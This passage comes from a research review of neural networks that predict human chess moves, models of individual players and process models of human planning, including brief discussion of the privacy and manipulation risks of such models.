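Random guessing is too low a baseline for judging Maia. Players have more than 30 legal moves on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), so a random guess would be right only about 3% of the time. Many positions also have an obvious move, such as taking back a piece, which a program can find without learning from human games. In the 2020 tests, the best Leela matched 46.0% of the moves made by 1900-rated players, and the best Maia matched 52.9%. Learning from human games therefore added about 7 percentage points to what a program could get from being good at chess.

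Even the best possible predictor could not score 100%, because people choose different moves in the same position. Tang and colleagues point out that even one player won't always choose the same move. Suppose that in half of all positions 90% of players choose the same move, and in the other half the most popular move attracts only 30%. A predictor that knew these percentages exactly would be right at most 60% of the time. Nobody knows the limit for chess, so it is hard to say how far 57.1% could be improved.

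The limit on accuracy probably depends on the player's strength. *Chessformer* reports that accuracy for weaker players seems to level off near 50%, while Maia-3's biggest gains over earlier predictors, up to 5 points, are on very strong players. The suggested explanation is that weak play is simple but inconsistent, while strong play is more consistent but takes more chess understanding to predict.

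*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) found a similar pattern with a smaller network that sees the last 20 moves by either side. Its accuracy was 49.5% for players rated below 1100 and 57.4% for those rated between 1900 and 1999. Across all levels, the person's move was among the network's five most probable moves 91% of the time, so even when the network's top prediction was wrong, the move played was usually among those five.

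### Predicting moves and errors without a model of people

If a very simple method can predict human moves, that supports the narrow sketch. The system in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (December 2025) relies on counts of short move sequences and uses only the last four moves by either side. It doesn't take the board position as input, so it can even suggest illegal moves.

The system first guesses which of its seven skill groups a game belongs to by finding the group whose counts make the game's moves most probable. After 16 moves, counting both sides, it guesses correctly 31.7% of the time, compared with about 14% by chance. It then uses that group's counts to predict the next move. This improved accuracy by up to 6.6% over a baseline that takes the most confident prediction from any of the seven sets of counts. The improvement was up to 39.1% when a prediction counted as correct if any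 of three guesses was right.

These figures are gains over a weak baseline and are not comparable with Maia-3's 57.1%. The paper describes the system's overall accuracy as relatively low. Accuracy is lowest about 50 moves into the game, counting both sides, where choosing by skill makes almost no difference. By then most positions are new, and short sequences of moves give little information about them. The system therefore shows that a program can detect traces of players' strength in their moves without any concept of a person. It is much weaker evidence that Maia works the same way, since Maia still does well after the opening.

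The stronger evidence for the narrow sketch comes from Anderson and colleagues' study of endgames with at most six pieces. They measured how dangerous a position was by the proportion of legal moves that were blunders. On a test set in which half of the moves played were blunders, this proportion alone predicted blunders with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings alone. Players rated 2700 blundered more often when the proportion was 0.9 than players rated 1200 did when it was 0.3.

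Anderson and colleagues also gave a version of the task to 720 visitors to chess forums. Each question showed two positions from real games, and the visitor had to say in which one White had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time. The prediction program, which relied almost entirely on the ratio, was right 79% of the time, even though the visitors had experience playing such positions. But the program had an unusual advantage, because it used a database of solved endgames to identify exactly which moves were bad.

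Predicting errors can depend mostly on the position and very little on the player, but the player still matters. When Anderson and colleagues compared players in the same position, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) supports the narrow sketch on different grounds, noting that Maia does not explicitly model the mental processes behind a player's decisions. That is true of Maia's design, but a network can learn things that nobody built into it.

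### Do these networks underpredict blunders?

Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and considers this a limitation of all earlier human chess predictors too. The argument is that blunders are rare, so they have little influence on training, and a network that predicts the most common move will favor sensible ones. If this is right, move predictors are worse at modeling human weakness than their accuracy suggests. But the paper gives no measurements of the effect, and the argument applies to the network's top prediction more than to its full list of probabilities.

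Suppose 100 players of the same rating reach the same position. Forty play the only sound move, 25 make one error, 20 make another, and 15 make a third. If a network has learned these frequencies exactly, its top prediction will always be the sound move, even though 60% of the players make an error. Its full set of probabilities still shows how often players err, because the probabilities of the three errors add up to 0.60.

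Since the loss is lowest at the true frequencies, training also discourages a network from giving errors too little probability. A second network that halved the probability of each error and gave the sound move 0.70 would have an average loss of 1.51, compared with 1.32 for the first. Each move influences the loss in proportion to how often people play it, so rare moves have little influence, as an accurate forecast requires. Both networks have the same move-matching accuracy, 40%, because both name the sound move.

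This matters for safety because a program that sets traps would use the total probability of error, not the most likely move. Someone who looked only at the first network's top predictions would conclude that it contained no information about the players' mistakes in this position.

A network can also easily seem to underpredict blunders when it doesn't. If 10% of players blunder in a certain kind of position, an accurate network will assign blunders a probability of 0.10 there. Someone who looks only at the games in which a player blundered will find that the network assigned each of those blunders a low probability. A fair check must also include the games in which the player didn't blunder.

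Real networks can still fall short of the ideal. If a network can't distinguish positions where 10% of players blunder from equally common positions where 50% do, its loss is lowest when it predicts 30% for both. That prediction is right on average but far too low for the positions where players blunder most often.

### Are the probabilities accurate?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. To test a move predictor's calibration on blunders, one could add up the probability it gives to blunders in each position, group positions with similar totals, and compare those totals with how often people blundered in each group. Published evaluations of these networks do not seem to include such a test, so the evidence about their calibration is indirect.

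*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports the average probability that several networks gave to the move the person played. On a set of fast games assembled to test Allie, the average was 0.44 for Allie, 0.41 for Maia-2 and 0.38 for the first Maia. *UniMaia* treats a higher average as a sign of better calibration, but the measure can reward overconfidence. In the example with 100 players, the network that knows the exact frequencies averages 0.285, while the network that halves the probability of every error averages 0.34, even though its probabilities are wrong.

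Tarun Kumar S also describes Otter's probabilities as better calibrated than those of a version without move history or clock information, citing as evidence that the person's move is more often among Otter's top five. That result depends only on how the network ranks the moves, not on whether moves given a probability of 0.20 are played about 20% of the time.

Perplexity is a better measure because a network can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. It is calculated from the average loss and can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave the network just as uncertain. Tang and colleagues report an average perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best of the nine older networks. Maia-2's probabilities are therefore closer overall to what people do, although the average doesn't show whether its probabilities for blunders are right.

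Zhang and colleagues had a version of Allie play people on Lichess, choosing moves at random according to its own probabilities, with its rating set to match the opponent's. If it gave errors too little probability, it should have played better than the people it was imitating. It performed like a player rated 1134 against opponents rated around 1100, but like a player rated only 2136 against opponents rated around 2500. For strong players, Allie seems to give serious errors too much probability, the opposite of what Tarun Kumar S describes. This evidence is fairly rough, because a program could make too many mistakes in some positions and too few in others and still have the right overall strength.

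One result suggests that the first Maia's probabilities were a poor guide to blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried using their move predictors to forecast blunders and found that specialized networks did far better. They mention this in a single sentence and don't say whether they added up the probabilities of all the bad moves or looked only at the most likely move. The specialized networks also had the advantage of being trained directly to predict blunders.

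### Evidence that the networks learn about people

Maia's accuracy depends on whose moves it predicts. When Tang and colleagues retested the older networks, the one trained on 1100-rated players matched 51.5% of moves by players rated up to 1600 but only 45.9% by players above 2000. For the network trained on 1900-rated players, the figures were 48.5% and 53.2%. The two networks have the same design and differ only in whose games they learned from. If they had learned only how to play well, one of them should have been better at predicting everyone.

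The Maia networks also predict errors better than engines do. McIlroy-Young and colleagues grouped moves by how much they reduced the player's chance of winning. Every network became less accurate as the moves got worse, but almost every Maia network was more accurate than every version of Leela at every level of move quality, including blunders. Versions of Leela from early in training play badly, so playing badly is not enough to predict which bad move a person will choose.

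Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 usually assigned a higher probability to the moves people played than the older 1900 network did. The difference was greater for blunders than for the best moves.

CSSLab pointed out that random mistakes would be impossible to predict. These results are therefore evidence against the simplest form of the narrow sketch, in which a predictor knows good chess and adds random mistakes. They don't show that the networks have learned why people make the mistakes they do.

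In principle, the current position contains nearly everything needed to choose the best move, so earlier positions should help mainly with predicting people. *Chessformer* reports that they help most with weaker players, and suggests that they provide information about the individual player. A player who has just overlooked one threat may be more likely to overlook the next. But a simpler explanation is that people tend to respond to whatever the opponent has just done. When Tarun Kumar S cut the number of past moves Otter could see from 20 to 5, its accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 54.0%, so most of what it gains from earlier moves seems to come from the very recent ones.

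## Models of individual players

Maia predicts the same moves for two 1500-rated players in the same position, even if one always attacks and the other trades queens at every chance. A network fitted to one player's games can distinguish that player from the other. Such a network is closer to what worries people about human models, because anyone who wants to beat or deceive a particular person gains more from knowing that person's habits than from knowing the average person's.

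### Continuing Maia's training on one person's games

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a trained Maia network, which means they trained it further on a single player's games. They did this for 400 Lichess players with average ratings between 1000 and 2000, and kept a tenth of each player's games for testing. The choice of starting network made little difference, so they used the one for 1900-rated players even for much weaker players.

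The personal networks predicted moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately, on average, than the best of the nine Maias did for the same player. These figures leave out the first five moves by each side. The gain depended heavily on how much the person had played:

| Games the player had played | Maia for that rating | Personal network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
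| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With only 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the network learned accidents of a small sample.

The researchers then used the 400 networks to identify players. They tested every network on 100 games by one unnamed player and picked the one that correctly predicted the most moves. This method identified the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing.

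A lead of about 5 percentage points is enough because it adds up over many moves. Suppose the right network predicts 55% of a player's moves and each wrong one predicts 50%. Over a game of 30 moves, the right network makes 1.5 more correct predictions on average, but luck typically shifts the difference by about 4 in either direction. Over 100 such games, the average lead is 150, and luck typically shifts it by only about 39. If each prediction succeeds or fails independently, a particular wrong network beats the right one about once in 20,000 attempts. The chance that any of the 399 wrong networks does so is about 2%, close to the error rate the researchers observed.

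Blunders alone identified the player 98.9% of the time, slightly better than all moves together. A program given only how much each move worsened the player's position was right at most 1.4% of the time, so what distinguishes players is which mistakes they make rather than how large those mistakes are. Some of these may be bad opening moves that a player repeats from memory, since the comparison doesn't seem to exclude the opening. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that a move predictor can capture one person's weaknesses.

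### Recognizing a player without predicting moves

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, built a network that identifies players but can't choose moves. It turns each game into a vector of 512 numbers. Training pulls the vectors of one player's games together and pushes those of different players apart, so the average over a player's games works as a fingerprint. To identify an unknown player, the program averages the vectors from 100 of that player's games and finds the candidate with the closest fingerprint. Each candidate's fingerprint is also an average over 100 games.

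With 2,844 candidates, the program was right 98% of the time, or 86% without the first 15 moves by each side. It did equally well on players whose games were not used in its training, so adding a new candidate takes 100 games and no further training. On the 400 players from the fine-tuning study, again without the first 15 moves, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 55% for the personal networks.

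Accuracy fell to 54% with 41,184 candidates, many of whom had played far fewer games. It was 31% when the program had to pick out top players from a pool of 2,157. The network had learned from amateurs, and very strong players tend to agree on the best move.

*Matilda* points out that personal models of this kind don't separate style from strength, so a program might recognize people partly by how well they play. Strength can't be the main explanation here, though, because the program still identified the player correctly about 93% of the time among players rated close to 1900.

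### Twenty games instead of 5,000

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take a typical person about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Maia4All that needs about 20 games to model a player, instead of 5,000. Maia4All builds on Maia-2, which has one learned vector for each of its 11 rating groups.

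They first chose "prototype" players with long records, in equal numbers from every rating group, then gave each one a separate vector and trained the network on their games. This made the network more sensitive to differences between individuals. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes with the most similar play and blends their vectors into a starting vector. Training then adjusts only that vector.

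Given 20 of a new player's games, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of the player's moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. With 500 games, it predicted only 53.7%. Adapting Maia-2 directly to 20 games, without the prototypes, yielded 51.9%. Much of the useful information in a short record therefore seems to be which known players the newcomer resembles. The matching network could also identify one of the 1,100 prototypes from about 20 games with 89% accuracy.

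In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025), Omi, Caccia and colleagues modeled 47,864 players individually. The models share a set of small adjustments to one network, and each player has a vector of 256 numbers that determines how those adjustments are mixed. Training took 12 to 13 seconds per player on one high-end processor, compared with about 20 minutes to fine-tune a separate network. Average accuracy at predicting moves rose from 54.4% with the shared network alone to 59.0% with the personal vectors. Given 100 games by one player, the system identified that player among all 47,864 with 94.4% accuracy.

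These vectors contain information about how each person plays, as well as identifying them. Omi and colleagues found players whose moves scored unusually high on Stockfish's measure of danger to the king, and computed the difference between their average vector and the average for all players. When they added this difference to the vectors of 2,000 other players, those players' simulated moves also scored higher on this measure, with modest effects on other traits. Averaging two players' vectors also gave nearly the same result as training a new vector on both players' games combined. A defender of the small-model view can fairly say that such a vector represents a person's habits, though only their habits in chess.

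The low-compute methods work less well for champions. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) kept Maia-2 frozen and trained one vector for each of 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Average move-prediction accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding a tree search cut accuracy to 26.3% but improved a style score that compares the overall pattern of board changes in a player's games and the program's. The distance between the patterns, where 0 means identical, fell from 0.141 to 0.101. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that the search may merely smooth out the pattern, and that differences between eras may be mistaken for personal style. The style score needs independent support because it improved even as the program got far more moves wrong.

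### Simulated games between eight grandmasters

A model might predict a person well against typical opponents but fail against a particular rival. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested whether separately built models of two players would reproduce the games those players played against each other. The eight players studied, who form 28 pairs, are among the world's strongest and include Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura.

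The base network has the same design as Maia-3, but Hanna trained it from scratch because Maia-3 may have been trained on the eight players' games. Hanna trained the new network first on Lichess games and then on elite tournament games, excluding any that Hanna could link to the eight. The personal models were trained only on games against outsiders. Hanna reserved the 1,609 games among the eight for the final comparison.

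Hanna personalized the network in two ways:

- The player-vector method works through the rating input. It replaces the 128 numbers that stand for the player's rating with 128 personal numbers, and training adjusts only those.
- The re-ranking method leaves the forecast alone until the end, then changes the scores of the five most probable moves. A small network, shared by all eight players, describes each of these moves in 32 numbers. Each player also has 32 personal numbers, and a move's score rises the more closely its numbers line up with the player's.

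On held-out games against outsiders, both methods passed the basic test of giving each player's moves a higher probability under that player's own numbers than under anyone else's. But the gain over the generic network was tiny. A probability of 0.300 would typically rise to 0.303 at most.

The models then played 10,000 games for each pair. To compare these with the real games, Hanna used total variation distance:

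distance = ½ × the sum of |simulated share − real share|

Suppose two players' real games are 50% Sicilian Defense, 30% Ruy Lopez and 20% Queen's Gambit, while their simulated games are 30%, 30% and 40%. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, so one simulated game in five would need a different opening for the shares to match. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no opening in common.

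| Comparison with the real games | Generic models | Personal models |
|---|---|---|
| Openings, player-vector method | 0.554 | 0.537 |
| Openings, re-ranking method | 0.555 | 0.437 |
| Wins, draws and losses, player-vector method | 0.164 | 0.150 |
| Wins, draws and losses, re-ranking method | 0.163 | 0.163 |

Re-ranking brought the openings closer to the real ones for 27 of the 28 pairs but didn't improve the results of the games. The player-vector method improved the results slightly and the openings very little. After seeing these figures, Hanna tried combining the two methods, which kept most of both gains.

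Hanna also tested whether the improvement depended on matching each model to the right player. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign eight personal models to eight names. For openings under re-ranking, the correct assignment matched the real games better than every other one. The average assignment had a distance of 0.580, compared with 0.555 for the generic models, so randomly assigned personal models did worse on average than generic ones. For wins, draws and losses under re-ranking, the correct assignment ranked only 8,096th.

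These figures are harder to interpret because there were few real games. Some pairs had played only 25, and so few games can differ a lot from two players' long-run habits. Hanna estimated that chance alone would produce an opening distance of about 0.32 if the re-ranked models were exactly right, and about 0.38 if the generic models were. This difference may account for roughly half of the improvement in openings. It does not explain why the correct assignment succeeded, because the wrong assignments use the same simulated games, matched to the wrong pairs.

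The simulations failed to capture a good deal. The simulated players never resigned or agreed to a draw, as grandmasters often do, and Hanna didn't compare how the two sets of games went after the opening. Stockfish also made poor moves less likely in the simulated games, by a factor of about seven for each pawn's worth of loss. This kept the games at a realistic standard but weakened the differences between players. *Amadeus* therefore provides little evidence about whether a personal model captures a grandmaster's weaknesses. It also can't show whether the remaining gap comes from imperfect models of individuals or from something specific to each pair, such as a player who takes more risks against one rival.

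### Repertoire and habit

An amateur's opening moves are nearly enough to identify them. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, a simple program that used only five of a player's opening moves in each game identified the right player 93% of the time, compared with 98% for the full network. When both programs were given only moves after the 15th, the simple program's accuracy fell to about 24% and the network's to 86%. Decision-making habits are harder to detect than opening choices because each move reveals less about them, so identifying a player by these habits takes a better method.

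Even the 86% partly reflects openings, because they shape the positions that follow. When the researchers mapped top players' games without the first 15 moves, games by players with the same favorite first move still lay close together. They also split individual players' games as White by whether the player opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. A player's two fingerprints were, on average, as far apart as those of two different people.

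Move prediction gives clearer evidence of habit. The 400 fine-tuned networks kept their lead over Maia throughout the game, although by the 15th move almost none of the positions had occurred in training. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate network for each of ten grandmasters. On average, each network predicted 48.3% of its own player's moves, while the other nine averaged 46.6% on the same moves. This advantage, measured by the probabilities the networks gave to the moves played, was largest in the opening but continued into the endgame.

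For an amateur with thousands of recorded games, a personal model therefore captures both an opening repertoire and habits of decision-making, including characteristic mistakes. For elite players, researchers have recovered little beyond their opening repertoire. In both cases, personalizing the model only modestly improves predictions that mostly fit everyone of similar strength. In the study by Omi and colleagues, the shared network was about nine-tenths as accurate as the personal ones.

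### What someone could do with a personal model

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) discusses the ethics of mimetic models, which are programs that learn from a specific person's data and simulate what that person would do in new situations. It calls that person the target, and distinguishes the target from the model's builder, its operator and anyone who interacts with it. The personal Maia networks are mimetic models, but the identification network isn't, because it doesn't simulate what a player would do.

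Identification is nevertheless the concern with the strongest evidence. A grandmaster may keep an anonymous account to try out new openings, and a program with 100 games from each of the grandmaster's accounts might link them. Playing different openings on each account would help hide the connection, but the grandmaster would play less naturally.

Players could also use these models to prepare for a particular opponent. They could practice against a model of next week's rival, take back moves to see how the rival would answer something else, or have a strong engine search for weaknesses that neither player knows about. Players already study their rivals' old games, and *Mimetic Models* leaves open whether simulation would work better. If it does, a player without access to such a model is at a disadvantage. In this use, the model imitates one person and predicts their errors, and the engine,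 which is built to win, looks for ways to exploit them.

A model that predicts a player's moves could be used to impersonate that player only in chess games, not in written messages. A tournament organizer could enter a model of an absent champion, and a cheat could use a model of an individual player to evade software that looks for engine-like play.

*Mimetic Models* is mainly concerned with conversation. A job applicant could rehearse an interview dozens of times with a model of the interviewer, try boasting and then modesty, and learn that the interviewer owns two dogs and has been through a hard divorce. Learning such things normally takes time and requires revealing something in return. With a model, the applicant risks nothing and can start again after every mistake, which makes the interviewer easier to manipulate. *Mimetic Models* expects the danger to depend on how faithful the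 model is, what kind of behavior it produces and how many situations it covers. A chess model can be fairly faithful, but it produces only moves and covers only one game. Its training data contain no statements of the player's beliefs, wishes or fears, and no record of how the player responds to praise or threats.

The methods also apply outside chess. Omi and colleagues identified players of Rocket League, a video game in which cars play soccer, and Tang and colleagues used their two-step training to make language models imitate individual writers. The figure of 20 games, or about 800 decisions, may matter most for Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits, because an engineer who reviews an AI's designs could easily leave a record that long. None of these studies tests whether 800 approvals and rejections would reveal what that engineer tends to overlook, but a proposal to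 avoid human models would have to consider records of this kind as well as chess games.

These studies also don't test whether a chess style predicts anything about a person away from the board, such as temperament or politics. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* did not examine gender or nationality, because the public Lichess data don't include them, but it warns that other learned representations have unintentionally captured private traits. Even without such correlations, a program that links an anonymous account to a named one connects the anonymous player to whatever is publicly known about the named player.

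## Whether move predictors capture how players think

A network personalized to one player can predict that player's typical blunders without showing how they happen. One player might lose bishops by stopping the calculation a move too early, and another by never considering the crucial capture. With more time to think, the first might improve a lot and the second hardly at all. Knowing only how often each player loses a bishop isn't enough to predict this difference, so it helps to know how players reach their moves when predicting their behavior under new conditions.

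### A skill estimate inside a chess language model

Looking inside a predictor is one way to find out whether it represents those steps. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on 16 million Lichess games, each written as a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The model learned only to predict the next character, without being given the rules, the position of the pieces or the players' ratings. The larger of two versions made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which plays roughly like a 1300-rated person.

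Karvonen then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. After each layer of calculation, the network holds 512 numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A probe this simple can't work out a chess position by itself, so if it succeeds, the network has already done most of the computation. One set of probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, although the network had seen only a list of moves.

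Another probe used the network's activity between moves 25 and 35 to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on an untrained network, because even random calculations preserve some traces of the moves. Learning to predict the games therefore added about 21 percentage points. The task was fairly easy, since it left out players rated between 1550 and 2050. When Karvonen trained a probe to estimate the exact rating, it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

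A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To check for this, Karvonen averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a "skill vector" of 512 numbers, which can be added to the network's activity while it plays:

new activity = old activity + α × skill vector

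The number α sets the size of the change, and a negative α subtracts the vector. The larger network then played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting under each condition, with these scores:

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Subtracting the vector made the network play far worse, so the skill estimate affects its moves. Adding the vector helped little in normal games, possibly because the network was already imitating stronger players than itself. It helped much more after 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the network classed the random moves as weak play and predicted more of it. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled, which supports this explanation.

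The random games also show how little the skill estimate contains. No weak player had made those moves. The probe could answer only "low" or "high", so it couldn't indicate any other explanation, but the network's own play also improved when the vector was added, as if the estimate had been set too low. The estimate seems to summarize how good the earlier moves were, and the network uses it to predict the next move. It doesn't show whether a player calculates badly, knows few openings or is in a hurry. A coach could make a similar estimate by averaging how much each move loses according to Stockfish, without knowing how the player thinks.

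Still, the network learned a fact about people that it had not been given, because doing so improved its predictions. This gives some support to viewing a predictor as a small model of people. The same result in Maia-3 would be weaker evidence, because Maia-3 receives the ratings as input, and a probe that found them would only be recovering that input.

### Features and biases in Maia

*Chessformer* takes a first look inside Maia-3 by training a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce part of Maia-3's calculations using 8,192 separate features. The paper then examines the positions and squares that activate each feature most strongly. Many features correspond to standard tactics, such as forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Other features are hard to understand until one sees which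 squares activate them.

Forks and pins are facts about the board, and a network trained to play the best move would need to detect them too. A feature specific to human play might respond to forks that players of a certain rating tend to miss. One could look for such features by comparing Maia-3 with the Leela network that *Chessformer* also describes, which has the same basic design but learned from engine games. The developers don't seem to have made this comparison. They call their findings preliminary and say that understanding how the network produces human-like play will take deeper analysis.

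Another approach is to test whether Maia's play shows known human biases, but nobody seems to have published a systematic test. The closest evidence comes from *Modeling the Centaur*, which paired a 1900-level Maia with a Leela network of about the same strength as a team against Stockfish. When the two disagreed, a third network, the manager, chose between their moves based only on the position. Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35, while the team with a trained manager scored 0.54. Choosing between their moves at random scored between 0.35 and 0.40.

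The manager could succeed only if Maia and Leela tend to make mistakes in different kinds of positions, so Maia's weaknesses must follow some pattern. But the study uses Maia as a stand-in for a human player without identifying those weaknesses or checking whether people share them.

A direct test could use a known habit of chess players, who often miss a quicker win after spotting a familiar one. An experimenter could show people pairs of positions that differ by a single piece, which blocks the familiar win in one of them. If people find the quicker win more often when the familiar one is blocked, Maia's probability for the quicker win should rise by a similar amount. A network that had learned only how hard each kind of win is to find would not predict this increase.

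### A process model of four-in-a-row

With a process model, researchers can test each supposed mental step separately, but chess is so complex that this is difficult. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so players can't memorize it and have to plan.

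Their model chooses a move in several steps. First, it estimates the value of a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth:

value = the sum of (weight of each pattern × number of times it appears) + random noise

The model then looks ahead by building a tree of moves and replies, always extending the line that seems best so far. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, initially valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The model searches White's replies to the first move and finds one that leaves Black with only 0.3. The first move is now worth 0.3, so the model extends the second move's line instead. It also drops moves that initially look poor, without searching them further.

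The last part of the model represents lapses of attention by randomly ignoring some of the patterns on the board before each move. If one of these is the opponent's row of three, the model may fail to block it. The model can also make this mistake because it pruned the blocking move or stopped searching too soon. It therefore distinguishes several causes of the same error, which a move predictor's list of probabilities does not.

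van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of 40 people who played against one another. For each person, they estimated the pattern weights, the amount of noise, the rate of lapses, the size of the tree and the threshold for pruning. They used four-fifths of the person's moves to estimate these numbers and the rest to test them. The model correctly predicted 40.8% of the test moves on average. They also compared it with 22 alternatives, some of which lacked one of its parts, and found that the patterns, the search and the lapses were all essential.

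The researchers then tested the model on things other than moves. In one experiment, they fitted it to people's games against a computer and used it to predict the same people's answers in two other tasks. It correctly predicted which of two moves a person would prefer in 58.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Its evaluations of positions correlated with people's own at 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These results are modest, but the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult positions.

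The model's search also predicted how long people took to move, with a correlation of 0.35. In an eye-tracking experiment with ten people, the squares the model considered matched the squares people looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. Nobody had fitted the model's choices to the eye movements, so this is fairly good evidence that its search resembles something people do.

In an experiment on expertise, 30 people played five sessions each, and their strength rose by about 90 rating points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for about 36 points and fewer lapses for about 46. Their judgment of patterns became slightly worse, if anything. In a separate experiment with time limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, people planned further ahead when they had more time, as the model predicts. But they didn't play any better, and the model suggests this was because they also overlooked more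 patterns.

This success doesn't prove that people use this procedure. The best-fitting model looks 4 to 6 moves ahead, which is further than players report or earlier studies found. Part of the reason is that the model stops searching at random points, often after its choice is effectively settled. Estimates of depth also depend on the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, the program that best matched people's first attempts at a puzzle usually looked just far enough ahead to solve it, from one to eight steps. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a version of the four-in-a-row model, which looks about five moves ahead, with a much simpler model of people who are new to a game.

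Psychologists have also long disagreed about whether experts mainly recognize patterns or mainly look further ahead, and *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) treats the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to that debate. A process model can contribute because it includes separate assumptions about patterns and search, unlike a network trained only to predict moves, which includes no assumptions about either.

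### Using a predictor to find what the process model misses

A predictor can still help researchers discover how people think. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on almost 11 million games of four-in-a-row played on a phone app. They tried 25 networks of different sizes, until larger ones predicted hardly any better. The best one predicted 41.7% of moves, compared with 34.9% for the process model. The process model did worse here than in the laboratory partly because the researchers now fitted one set of parameters to all players, and the players were different too.

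The network had no information about patterns, search or attention beyond what it had learned from the moves. It predicted better than the process model but offered no explanation of the players, so predictive accuracy does not measure how well a model explains people. The network was useful for finding where the process model was wrong.

In about 2.7 million test positions, the process model favored a different move from the one the person played. Most positions beyond the opening had occurred only once, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had failed to capture a systematic pattern or the person had done something odd. The network could help because it had learned from many similar positions. If it confidently predicted the person's move, the process model was probably missing something, but if it also failed to predict the move, the move was probably an unpredictable mistake.

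Kuperwajs and colleagues examined the positions where the two sets of predictions differed most and tried three changes:

- Players often open in a corner, especially the upper left, although this has no strategic benefit. Adding this bias improved the process model slightly.
- The process model often overlooked an immediate loss because attacking moves elsewhere looked so attractive that it pruned the defensive move. Neither people nor the network made this error systematically. Giving more weight to immediate threats improved the model considerably more.
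- Some players seemed to build or block rows that no longer had room for a fourth piece. Adding these "phantom" patterns brought no further improvement, so the researchers found no evidence that people use them.

The preference for corners shows that a move predictor can learn a human bias, at least in this simpler game. But the network represents the bias only as a higher probability for certain squares, which doesn't explain where it comes from. The defensive error is more informative because it involves several parts of the process model working together. The researchers say this error would have been nearly impossible to find without the network.

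Even so, the improved process model closed only about a tenth of the gap with the network in average loss per move. Most of what the network had learned about these players still has no explanation in terms of mental steps.

### Features taken from chess textbooks

*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, published in April 2025, describes a program meant to get closer to players' reasoning by building in what textbooks teach them. The program tracks 16 features of a game. Five count how often each kind of piece has moved, and the others cover principles such as controlling the center, castling early and not bringing the queen out too soon. A simple classifier then uses the values of these features before and after a move to predict whether a person would play it.

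The paper's full title claims a 25% improvement, and its tables report accuracies of 80% to 84%, compared with 47% to 53% for Maia. But these accuracies almost certainly measure different things. The classifier labels one move at a time as "played" or "not played". The researchers used equal numbers of each, so guessing would score about 50%. Maia picks one move from all the legal ones, where guessing would score about 3%. Maia's figures closely match its usual accuracy on that task. If they came from the balanced test instead, Maia would be no better than guessing at telling the moves people play from those they don't, which is very hard to believe.

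Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and the classifier is right 83% of the time about both played and unplayed moves. It would correctly label about 24 of the 29 unplayed moves but wrongly label the other 5 as played. In most positions, it would therefore label several moves as played, and someone would still have to choose among them.

When the researchers instead estimated how likely each move was, a task much closer to Maia's, they couldn't match Maia's performance. They also studied only openings in games between players rated 1200 to 1600, who are the most likely to follow textbook advice. So the paper doesn't show that these features predict moves better than Maia does.

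One advantage of the features is that a reader can see what each of them means. If the classifier relies heavily on control of the center, that suggests a hypothesis about what players care about, but it isn't yet evidence of how they think. A player who castles on the eighth move may have weighed the king's safety or may be repeating a memorized opening, and the feature has the same value in both cases.

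### Centaur and the dispute over prediction

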